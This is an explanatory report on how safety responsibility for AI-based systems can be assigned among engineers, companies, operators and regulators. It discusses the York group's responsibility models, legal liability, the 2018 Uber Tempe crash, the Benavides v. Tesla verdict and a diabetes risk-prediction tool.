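# Assigning safety responsibility across the life of an AI system, from engineers to decision makers

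## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm people or the environment, such as an aircraft, car, nuclear power station or medical device. Many of these systems now contain AI components that do part of what a human operator used to do. For example, an inspection drone steers itself around obstacles, and diagnostic software estimates how likely a patient is to have a heart attack. Many people shape such a system before anyone uses it. Some collect the training data or write the software libraries, some train and test the model, and others approve, buy and deploy the system. After an accident, these people are harder to identify than the operator, who may be blamed for something that was the responsibility of someone earlier in the process.

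Researchers at the University of York, including safety engineers, lawyers and philosophers, have developed the most complete proposal for assigning safety responsibility across the life of an AI system. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers record, early in a system's life, which tasks affect safety, who holds each task, and what liability might follow. The holder, which the York group calls an "actor", may be a person, an organisation or an AI component.

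The proposal makes two claims. The first, the allocation claim, is that writing down roles and potential liability early reduces risk. This reveals tasks that nobody has been assigned, tasks that two teams each assume the other is doing, and conflicting duties given to one person, while these problems can still be fixed. The second, the diligence claim, is that records showing how carefully people did their tasks protect engineers and decision makers from unfair blame.

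Either claim could be true while the other is false. The allocation claim is about accidents that never happen, so the evidence for it has to come from comparing systems or from tracing past accidents to a missing or unclear role. The diligence claim is about how courts, regulators, employers and newspapers act after an accident. Ryan and colleagues tried their method on one past accident and one medical prediction tool, and wrote that they had yet to show that it finds and eases real responsibility problems. A later white paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, narrows the scope to physical systems whose AI has a specific task, and excludes general models such as ChatGPT.

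### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and a plan for allocating responsibility has to distinguish them. The York group adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) put every statement of responsibility into the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". Anyone using this form must specify the actor, the occurrence and the sense of "responsible".

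Suppose a hospital runs a self-driving linen trolley. The manufacturer assigns one of its engineers to test the obstacle sensor in dim light, but she skips the test to meet a deadline. The test would have exposed a fault, and some months later the trolley runs into a visitor in a dark corridor and breaks his ankle. The formula yields four different statements about this case.

- **Role responsibility:** the engineer is responsible for testing the sensor in dim light. This was true from the day she got the job, whether or not anyone came to harm.
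- **Causal responsibility:** the engineer is responsible for the broken ankle, in the sense that her omission contributed to it. So is the trolley, and so is whoever left the corridor lights off.
- **Legal liability:** the manufacturer is responsible for the broken ankle, because a court can order it to pay compensation.
- **Moral responsibility:** the engineer is responsible for skipping the test, because it is fair to ask her why she did so, and perhaps to blame her.

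Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, has a shorter version: "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault".

The causal sense is the least demanding. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be *a* cause, so investigators need not argue about which cause mattered most. They suggest checking whether the act or omission was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The skipped test, the dark corridor and the visitor's presence were together enough to break an ankle, and the other two would not have been enough without the skipped test. A trolley can meet this criterion, and it can have tasks. Porter and colleagues deny that it can be morally or legally responsible, because it cannot choose to act differently and no legal system treats an AI system as a person.

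A role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the abilities and support the person has, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Porter and colleagues give the example of an engineer ordered to meet a deadline that would prevent her from making the product safe. The trolley engineer may have been in that position, in which case part of the fault lies in how her employer set up the job.

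The York group has changed the concept it uses for moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into attributability (the actor caused the thing voluntarily and could have foreseen what would follow) and accountability (the actor also fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others, and so deserves blame). In the white paper, Ryan and colleagues find this vocabulary too condemnatory for safety work and prefer answerability. A person is answerable for something if others can fairly ask her to justify it, and whether she deserves blame depends on the reasons she then gives. If the trolley engineer can show that the test rig was broken and that she reported it, she has answered, and whoever read her report is the next person to be asked. The diligence claim depends on people having such answers ready in writing.

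In the York scheme, legal liability requires both causal responsibility and a legal duty. Naming a person beside a task therefore does not settle who pays or who goes to court, but it does make the legal duty easier to prove. The law decides what duties a person has, but a document assigning her the dim-light test is good evidence of how far her duty reached. Allocation can thus increase the legal exposure of the people the diligence records are meant to protect, and the proposal helps them only if the protection outweighs the added exposure.

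### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the liability sink

The York group's proposal is meant to address three problems, each with its own literature. The oldest is the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (2017) returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility*, with oil spills and bank failures in mind, and explained why the two obvious remedies, blaming only individuals and blaming only the organisation, both fail. The first punishes some people who could not have prevented the outcome, and even after everyone has taken a fair share of the blame, the harm is far larger than the sum of their mistakes. If only the organisation is blamed, all its members are treated as equally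 guilty or equally innocent.

Thompson is strict about individual excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation, but if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, leaving nobody responsible. Ignorance of a mistake doesn't excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because the firm rewarded speed.

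Thompson's remedy resembles the York proposal but also contains a criticism of it. An organisation should name specific people in advance to oversee its structure, with the power to order or recommend changes, so that if they neglect this "we will know whom to blame". But Thompson doubts that adding this duty to existing jobs is enough. The overseers need new positions, independent of the pressures on everyone else. They also need inside knowledge, which is hard to get without growing close to the people they watch. A development team that draws up its own chart of roles has this knowledge but may lack the independence.

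Learning machines make responsibility hard to assign even when few people are involved. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. An operator who runs a machine as the manufacturer specified accepts responsibility for the results, and if the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning in use, because neither party can predict what it will do. In one example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer built the system correctly, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the mistake is not a defect in the ordinary sense. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control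 to be justly held responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap.

The argument is weaker when applied to decisions people make before the machine acts. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate issue. For the York group, it is a large part of the issue. People chose the training data, decided which tests were sufficient and approved the release, and each of them could have foreseen a good deal. The proposal cannot provide a culprit when all of them decided well and the system still failed.

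Some philosophers, including Lauritz Munch, argue that a responsibility gap can be welcome because it spares individuals unfair blame and relieves them of hard decisions. Ryan and colleagues reply that unclear responsibility itself exposes people to unfair blame, and that it also keeps investigators from learning how to prevent the next accident.

Much of that unfair blame may fall on a "liability sink", a person, usually the operator, who absorbs liability for faults that others built into the system. The term comes from work on doctors who use AI. Porter and colleagues say operators end up in this position partly because the nearest operator is often the easiest party to sue. They cite the safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, who alone carried criminal liability.

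In an earlier preprint, Elish (2016) called a similar idea the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The published version, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), describes a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. The concept is broader than the liability sink because it covers press coverage and public opinion as well as the law.

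Elish's leading case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they shut off the emergency pumps. Their actions made the accident worse, but designers had left out the indicator, managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a troublesome pipe, and regulators had paid little attention to valve maintenance. The presidential commission acknowledged systemic causes but still wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident.

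### Safety cases and just culture

The York group wants its records to go into the safety case, which developers of many safety-critical systems already prepare, rather than into a new kind of document. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. It starts with a broad claim (the trolley is acceptably safe in hospital corridors), divides it into narrower ones (the sensor detects a standing adult in dim light) and attaches evidence to each, such as a test report. A regulator or an independent assessor then reviews the argument and may approve the system based on it.

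To make a system "acceptably safe", developers have to bring its risks down to a tolerable level and then reduce them further as far as they reasonably can. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and someone has to accept it. If even the best-made system carries some risk, an accident does not prove that anyone did a bad job. Ryan and colleagues infer from this that it may be unfair to hold developers responsible if they exercised due diligence, meaning the care that a reasonable person in their role would have taken.

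The York group finds little agreement on what good practice is in machine learning, although one catalogue already listed more than 400 standards. An engineer who writes conventional aviation software, by contrast, can show that she followed an accepted standard. A machine learning developer can keep immaculate records and still face an expert witness who says that careful people would have run a different test. Ordinary records of who does what are also too coarse. Project managers use charts to mark who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each high-level task, but in the white paper Ryan and colleagues judge these charts inadequate for a supply chain with many firms or for establishing legal liability.

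Safety engineers also try to maintain a just culture, in which people can report errors and worries without fear of unfair blame, because organisations that punish every mistake soon stop hearing about them. A file that records who did what can undermine this culture if staff know that lawyers may one day read it. Some bodies respond by avoiding the language of blame. NHS England, for example, has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause". Porter and colleagues think this worry can go too far, since causing something is only one condition of being liable for it, and an inquiry that avoids discussing causes will learn less. Thompson similarly argues that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave later decision makers poorer guidance because it declined to judge individuals.

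### When proof of care helps in law

Evidence of diligence is useful in law to the extent that liability depends on fault. The most common case is negligence, the main ground for claiming compensation for accidental harm in Britain, the United States and other common law countries. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by failing to act as a reasonable person in that position would, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Good records are relevant to breach. Courts may look at industry standards, published guidance and expert evidence to decide what reasonable care required, and a developer who can show that she assessed the risks and followed the guidance has a strong argument that she did not breach her duty.

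Some statutes go further and make diligence a defence to a criminal charge. Under the UK's Food Safety Act 1990, a business that has sold unsafe food escapes conviction if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence.

Strict liability, by contrast, does not depend on fault. In Britain, the producer of a defective product must compensate people injured by the defect, however careful the producer was. The manufacturer's test records may help to show what was or was not wrong with the trolley, but if it counts as defective, evidence of care does not excuse the manufacturer. The York group added this limit gradually. Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would arguably be unreasonable to find someone liable who had diligently followed good safety practice, and in the white paper they repeat the point but confine it to fault-based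 liability.

Britain's main law on workplace safety, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, shows how much the burden of proof matters. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 sets a similar duty towards other people whom the business may put at risk, such as the hospital's visitors, and section 6 sets one for businesses that design, make or supply equipment for use at work. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), courts have interpreted "reasonably practicable" by weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. A business may leave a risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to it.

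Breaching these duties is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. The York formula ties liability to a harm that has already occurred, so it fits negligence better than it fits this Act. The prosecution has to prove that the business exposed people to a real risk. Under section 40, the business must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. A safety case that explains which precautions the developers considered, and why they rejected some of them, is close to what a business needs to prove this.

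Ryan and colleagues describe the Act as a source of criminal sanctions for organisational failures, but it also applies to individuals. Section 7 requires every employee to take reasonable care for the safety of anyone their acts or omissions at work may affect. Section 37 makes directors, managers and similar officers guilty alongside the company if its offence happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Courts have taken "manager" here to mean someone with real authority over the company's policy, so the trolley engineer would come under section 7 instead. The prosecution has to prove her carelessness beyond reasonable doubt, because section 40 does not shift the burden of proof onto her.

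This makes the records more valuable to the company than to the engineer. The company has to prove that it did enough, and can hardly do that without written records, whereas the engineer doesn't have to prove anything. A dated report of a broken test rig would help her greatly, but a blank entry for the dim-light test would help the prosecution.

Engineers seldom pay compensation themselves. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, so it must pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. The injured person could also sue the employee, who remains liable, but the employer has the money and usually the insurance. The UK Supreme Court gave this as one justification for the rule in 2012. Another was that the employer created the risk by setting up the activity for its own benefit. In principle, the employer can try to recover the money from the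 careless employee. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), where the employer's insurers had sued a lorry driver in the employer's name. Insurers later agreed among themselves not to pursue such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

An employed engineer therefore has more to fear from other consequences than from damages. She may be prosecuted under section 7 or, if gross negligence has killed someone, for manslaughter. A regulator may bar her from certain work, a professional body may discipline her, and she may lose her job and her reputation. Records showing that she took care can help her before a court or tribunal, which has to consider them. They do much less to protect her reputation, because the public forms its view sooner. Elish notes that on 11 April 1979, two weeks after the Three Mile Island meltdown and about two months before the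 nuclear regulator published its report, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error.

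## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: who was blamed and who was not

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The York group first tried its method on this crash. Few accidents involving AI have left such detailed evidence, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data and cabin video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers both the last seconds before the impact and how Uber had organised its testing.

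### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, nearly 120 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

Uber's software labelled each object its sensors detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the typical behaviour of things with that label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it often treated the relabelled object as stationary. It always treated objects labelled "other" as stationary.

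| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
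| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label would have helped only if it had lasted. The designers had not included crossing the road among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously under the same label.

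At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. An emergency rule then made the software hold back braking for one second. This delay was meant to allow time to rule out a false alarm and for the driver to take over, but the software didn't alert the driver while it waited. After that second, it would brake hard only if the hardest braking Uber allowed could prevent the collision altogether. That was not possible, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

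The driver looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. She was already looking at the road when the alert sounded. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### The findings and their legal results

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road and the automated system while distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated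 vehicle testing.

The agency investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and does not assign fault or liability. Ryan and colleagues therefore drew up a table that matches the agency's main findings to the people or organisations whose task was involved, and to the legal outcome for each. The version below adds two more of the agency's findings, on Uber's braking rule and the removal of a second operator.

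| Finding | Who held the task | Did it contribute? | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver was not watching the road | Safety driver | Yes, as the probable cause | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Supervisors rarely checked drivers' attention | Uber | Yes | Never tested in court |
| Uber assessed the risks of its experimental system poorly | Uber | Yes | Never tested in court |
| Volvo's automatic braking was off | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation | It increased the risk | Never tested in court |
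| Uber's software held back emergency braking | Uber | It increased the risk | Never tested in court |
| Uber had removed the second operator | Uber | It increased the risk | Never tested in court |
| Uber's safety culture was inadequate | Uber as a whole | Yes | Never tested in court |
| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk | Herzberg | Yes | None |
| Government oversight was weak | Arizona and federal regulators | Yes, in Arizona's case | None |
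| The emergency services responded promptly | Emergency services | No | None |

In 2019 prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled the family's civil claim out of court without admitting liability. The driver pleaded guilty in 2023. Ryan and colleagues regret the settlement because a trial could have tested who is liable for such accidents. They add in their white paper that a company may settle to avoid setting a precedent and to keep litigation from exposing how it operates.

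For most of Uber's failures, the York table lists no known legal duty, and without one there can be no legal liability in the York scheme. Uber had few specific rules to break. Arizona did not require an application to test a self-driving car with a person inside, and the federal road safety regulator only invited developers to submit a safety report. Sixteen had done so by the time of the NTSB report, while 62 held permits to test in California. But a company that puts cars on public roads normally owes other road users a duty of care under negligence law, whether or not a regulator has written rules for its technology. The lack of specific rules may help explain why no regulator acted before the crash, but it would not have defeated a negligence claim.

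### The case against the driver

The driver's conviction rested at least partly on her own conduct. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the 39 minutes she spent on public roads. She looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked away from the same stretch of road for 26.5 seconds without a break.

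Uber had also warned and trained her. The company banned phone use at the wheel and treated it as grounds for dismissal. Arizona law forbids drivers from watching television. Uber's three-week course included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks. She had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the software driving.

Police later tested visibility by driving the same car towards an officer who stood with a bicycle near where Herzberg had been.

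The officer at the wheel could see the other officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The driver told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but data from the tablet and the streaming services contradicted her.

In the white paper, Ryan and colleagues treat the safety driver as a potential liability sink. The term fits only part of her situation, because she pleaded guilty to an offence based on her own conduct and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of the system as a factor. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that automation complacency explained why she watched a show at the wheel. Complacency may explain why she felt safe doing so, but it is a weak excuse for breaking a rule she knew, and by Thompson's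 reasoning it would also excuse every other driver.

### How earlier decisions moved risk onto the driver

The safety driver's inattention was so dangerous because Uber had removed or weakened several other safeguards. The Volvo came with a system that warned the driver of pedestrians and braked for them. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, also found that the car avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly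 before hitting it.

Uber's emergency braking did not fully replace Volvo's. Uber's engineers had limited it because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before braking might be reasonable in a system under development. The greater problem was combining that pause with a rule against braking hard only to make a collision less severe.

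Until autumn 2017, a second operator sat beside the driver and recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave this job to the driver, with a tablet that made it simpler. This change allowed Uber to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. The second operator could spot hazards, and their presence reminded the driver to watch the road.

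Supervisors could have reviewed the cabin video, but they rarely did unless someone had reported a driver. Uber knew that some drivers used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The Tempe site alone employed 254 drivers, so these few checks probably missed others.

Uber had a practical reason for most of these decisions, but together the decisions left the driver as the main protection against a fatal mistake by the software. People are poor at monitoring automated systems, and tend to get worse as the systems become more reliable. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this. Some of the technical obstacles were also easier to overcome than they had seemed. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, so that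 Volvo's system could stay on. In Uber's own simulation, its updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

The York group takes its account of the pressures behind these decisions from Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). According to Ryan and colleagues' summary, staff were under pressure to deliver a working system because they feared for the organisation's survival, and some felt unable to raise safety concerns. The company collected more driving data than it could review promptly, so it was slow to learn from problems. It also prioritised normal driving performance over safety and relied too heavily on drivers to stay alert for long periods.

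This pressure complicates moral responsibility. Ryan and colleagues (2024) hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because pressure may have made that failure less than voluntary. This is an odd conclusion, since at least some of the pressure came from within Uber. The white paper handles the problem better by treating Uber as answerable for the risk analysis, while individual employees could cite the pressure when asked to justify their part in it.

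### What named roles and records would have changed

Uber lacked the kind of document that the York group recommends. It had no formal safety plan and no written procedure assigning responsibility for assessing risk. The NTSB saw the consequences of these gaps in the events that led to the crash, which gives the allocation claim some support. With a written list of roles, someone might have had to approve the decision to switch off Volvo's braking and explain what would replace it. Someone might also have had the job of considering all the lost safeguards together.

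But two of the neglected tasks had been assigned. Uber had made its head of operations responsible for safety as well, and terminal managers were supposed to spot-check the cabin video. These assignments achieved little because the head of operations had no experience in safety management and nobody made sure that the terminal managers did the checks. The head of operations also had to judge the safety of their own operations, which is the kind of conflict Thompson warns about. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department under an experienced manager and made its operational safety and training teams independent of development and testing.

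Uber recorded spot-checks only when they revealed a violation, so it could not show how often managers had made them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash. A complete log might have exposed the lack of checks, but a manager would still have had to read it and act on it.

The evidence was also very uneven. Investigators timed the driver's glances and traced her streaming history, but the public record contains nothing comparable about the people who designed the braking rule or approved removing the second operator. The NTSB report mentions a few job titles and names no employees. Ryan and colleagues therefore had to represent Uber as a single institution, which they describe as a case of the problem of many hands. A civil trial might have produced internal emails and testimony about who made which decision, but the settlement prevented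 one. The NTSB report could not have been used at such a trial, because US law bars it as evidence in civil claims for damages.

The crash offers little evidence for the diligence claim. No engineer or manager was charged, so none needed records as a defense. Uber could not document its own checks, yet no court found it liable. Poor records may even have been legally safer for the company and its staff, since detailed ones would have given prosecutors and the family's lawyers names to pursue.

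### A jury divides the fault: *Benavides v. Tesla*

In a later Florida case, a civil claim did reach a jury. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

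In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the verdict included $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee was a customer using a product on sale to the public, while the driver in Tempe was an employee testing an experimental system. Both drivers were distracted by a phone, however, and the Florida jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla. It did not have to decide which Tesla engineer was at fault, because the claim was against the company. People injured by a product do not necessarily need to trace the failure to a named engineer to win compensation, though doing so may help prevent another accident.

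In a case like this, a company that must pay compensation could still use records of how carefully it considered a risk to argue against punitive damages, which are meant to punish bad conduct. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation supports Tesla's appeal by arguing that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. It also points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

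The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the court to overturn the verdict. They argued that it would expand product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt safety features not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

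## York's responsibility models and the diabetes prediction tool

When the York group analysed the Tempe crash, it already knew which tasks had failed. But its method is also meant for use during development, before anything has gone wrong. A team draws a diagram of who does what, imagines each task failing, and traces the consequences to everyone who depends on that task.

Before the technique was applied to AI, *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis* (Lock, Storer and Sommerville, 2009) proposed it as a way to find hazards in systems that combine people and technology and involve several organisations. *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience* (Baxter and Sommerville, 2011) defined a responsibility as a duty that an agent carries out with certain resources in a particular context. The York group adopted the basic diagram of agents, responsibilities and resources, and the practice of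 checking each responsibility against a list of possible failures. The earlier models covered operational work, such as managing a fire. Ryan and colleagues extended them to the people who develop and regulate a system, and labelled the links with the senses of responsibility that Porter and colleagues distinguish.

### The parts of a diagram

The diagrams contain actors, occurrences and resources. Actors can be individual people, institutions or AI-based systems, and each type has its own symbol. A single symbol marked "1..N" represents many unidentified people who do the same job.

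An occurrence, drawn as a rectangle, is a decision, an action or an omission. An asterisk after its name means that it belongs to an AI-based system. A resource is something that one actor produces or maintains and others may rely on, such as a database, a warning message or a regulator's policy. Resources often connect people who never meet, such as a nurse who records a blood test in a database and an engineer who later trains a model on the result.

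Lines between these elements show five kinds of relationship:

- "Responsible for" connects an actor with an occurrence or a resource. The label also gives the type of responsibility, such as a task that comes with a role, a moral obligation or a legal duty.
- "Uses" shows that an actor draws on a resource or occurrence, though the actor might be able to manage without it.
- "Subordinate to" shows who has power over whom. In the Tempe diagram, Uber is subordinate to the federal road safety regulator, even though safety reports were voluntary.
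- "Association" covers looser connections, for example between a task and the document it produces.
- "Acts as" shows that one actor stands in for another. The white paper omits this relationship, although AI components often stand in for people.

### Drawing the model and looking for failures

The 2024 paper by Ryan and colleagues gives a procedure for building the diagram. It calls for a team with varied expertise, which for a medical tool would mean clinicians, machine learning engineers, safety specialists and lawyers. The team works backwards from the system in use:

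1. List the main people, institutions and AI components involved in operating and developing the system.
2. List the tasks and resources that matter during operation, including the system's outputs and any legal or compliance duties.
3. For each of these, add the development tasks and resources that lie behind it.
4. Decide how the elements are related, and label each relationship.
5. Arrange everything in a diagram.

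Compliance duties include following standards that the law does not impose, because ignoring them can still lead to sanctions.

The result is the initial model, which shows everything going to plan. The team then uses it as a template for one or more analysed models, in which something goes wrong. It identifies possible failures by going through a list of guidewords, a method taken from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). Chemical engineers use HAZOP to ask, for instance, what would happen if a process received too much of an ingredient. The York researchers keep the established guidewords for technical resources and have their own seven groups of guidewords for occurrences.

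The group illustrates the method with a car in which software watches for pedestrians and warns of collisions, and a safety driver intervenes if necessary. Ryan and colleagues consider only a few failures here, such as a late or missing warning. The table extends the exercise to all seven groups.

| Guidewords | Meaning | Possible failure in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient, partial | The actor does the task but does not meet all the requirements | The software detects a pedestrian but predicts her path poorly |
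| Misassigned | The task does not suit the actor who has it | The driver must judge whether a sensor is misaligned, without training |
| Overloaded | The actor has too many tasks, or they are too demanding | The driver must also log the software's mistakes |
| Duplicated, conflicting | Two actors do similar tasks and may contradict each other | The software warns of a pedestrian, but the driver sees an empty road |
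| Missing, never, omitted | Nobody does the task | The software gives no warning |
| Early, late, out of order | The timing or sequence is wrong | The warning comes when the car can no longer stop |
| Incorrect, wrong value | The actor makes some other mistake | The software places the pedestrian on the wrong side of the road |

For each failure, the team works out the effect on safety and on the other actors, then relabels the lines. If the warning comes late, the software's task of monitoring the road becomes causal responsibility for the late warning, and the driver's task of intervening becomes answerability for intervening too late. An AI component can never acquire more than causal responsibility. If someone did their task properly, the label need not change, even if the outcome was bad.

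The driver is the only person in this small example, so nobody else can be answerable. The team can correct this by adding the people who designed, trained and tested the software. How far back the team traces the chain affects who appears responsible.

None of the seven groups of York guidewords clearly covers responsibilities that were "not communicated", which Baxter and Sommerville included in their list of failures. For example, an organisation can assign a task to a suitable person who has enough time to do it, but forget to tell them.

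### From patient records to a wrong treatment

The York group's forward-looking example is a tool that several of its members were developing for people with type 2 diabetes, who often develop other conditions. During a consultation, the tool uses the patient's recent test results to predict whether the risk of a particular condition or event, such as a heart attack, is high or low over the next six months. The tool does not recommend treatment, and the clinician can ignore it.

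An earlier safety study of the tool, *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023), examined how wrong predictions of high blood pressure could harm patients. A patient wrongly labelled high risk may receive unnecessary medication, with side effects from dizziness to severe swelling, while one wrongly labelled low risk may go untreated and have a heart attack or stroke.

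The initial model has one diagram for development and another for use. In the development diagram, staff at many clinics maintain a patient database, and software companies supply tools. An AI developer uses the database and tools to train and test the predictor. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) supplies guidelines that help define high and low risk, and the medical devices regulator approves the safety assessment. In the use diagram, the clinician consults the tool, the records and the patient, whose task is to answer questions about their health.

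This exercise exposed some tasks that nobody was responsible for. One was checking the software tools for bugs, which is difficult because many are general-purpose libraries and the developer may not have access to their source code. Another was defining good practice for AI in medical devices. In the 2024 paper, nobody was responsible for this because the guidance was not yet established. In the white paper, Ryan and colleagues assume that the health regulator is responsible, and cite principles drawn up by British, American and Canadian regulators.

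The team then looked for problems with the patient database. Among records that documented the patient's background, about 20 came from less deprived patients for every one from a more deprived patient. About 15% of the more deprived group's data was missing, compared with about 5% of the less deprived group's. Ryan and colleagues are unsure why. Clinics may differ in how they test patients and report results, and people in deprived areas may find it harder to get healthcare.

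A combined figure would hide the problem. Because the less deprived group outnumbers the other 20 to 1, the overall share of missing data is about 5.5%, close to that group's own figure. The amount also depends on what one counts. In the earlier safety study, Ryan Conmy and colleagues found that more than half the values were missing for a typical variable.

Suppose that a man from a deprived area visits his doctor. His risk of a heart attack is high, but the tool has learned little from patients like him and predicts a low risk. The doctor had been considering treatment, decides against it, and the man has a heart attack. In the York model, the fault passes through these stages:

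| Task or resource | Failure | Holder | Responsibility after the heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining patient records | Partial | Staff at many clinics | Each contributed very little |
| Training database | Biased | Nobody collected it for this purpose | A responsibility gap |
| Training and testing the predictor | Insufficient | AI developer | Answerable |
| Prediction | Opposite of the truth | The tool | Causal only |
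| Diagnosis and treatment | Incorrect | Clinician | Answerable, and possibly liable for compensation |

The clinic staff are an example of what the philosopher Frank Hindriks calls "insignificant hands". One missing blood test barely affects the database, but thousands of missing tests do. The staff were also keeping records to treat their patients, and nobody had asked them to produce training data. Ryan and colleagues think it could still be reasonable to ask staff about their record-keeping if the answers would help improve it.

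The table makes the developer's part easier to see, but it does not prove that the biased data caused this particular heart attack. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can establish such a link with certainty, because the model is too opaque. A patient suing for negligence must prove causation, so a lawyer would probably find it easier to build a case against the doctor, whose decision is in the patient's notes, than against the developer.

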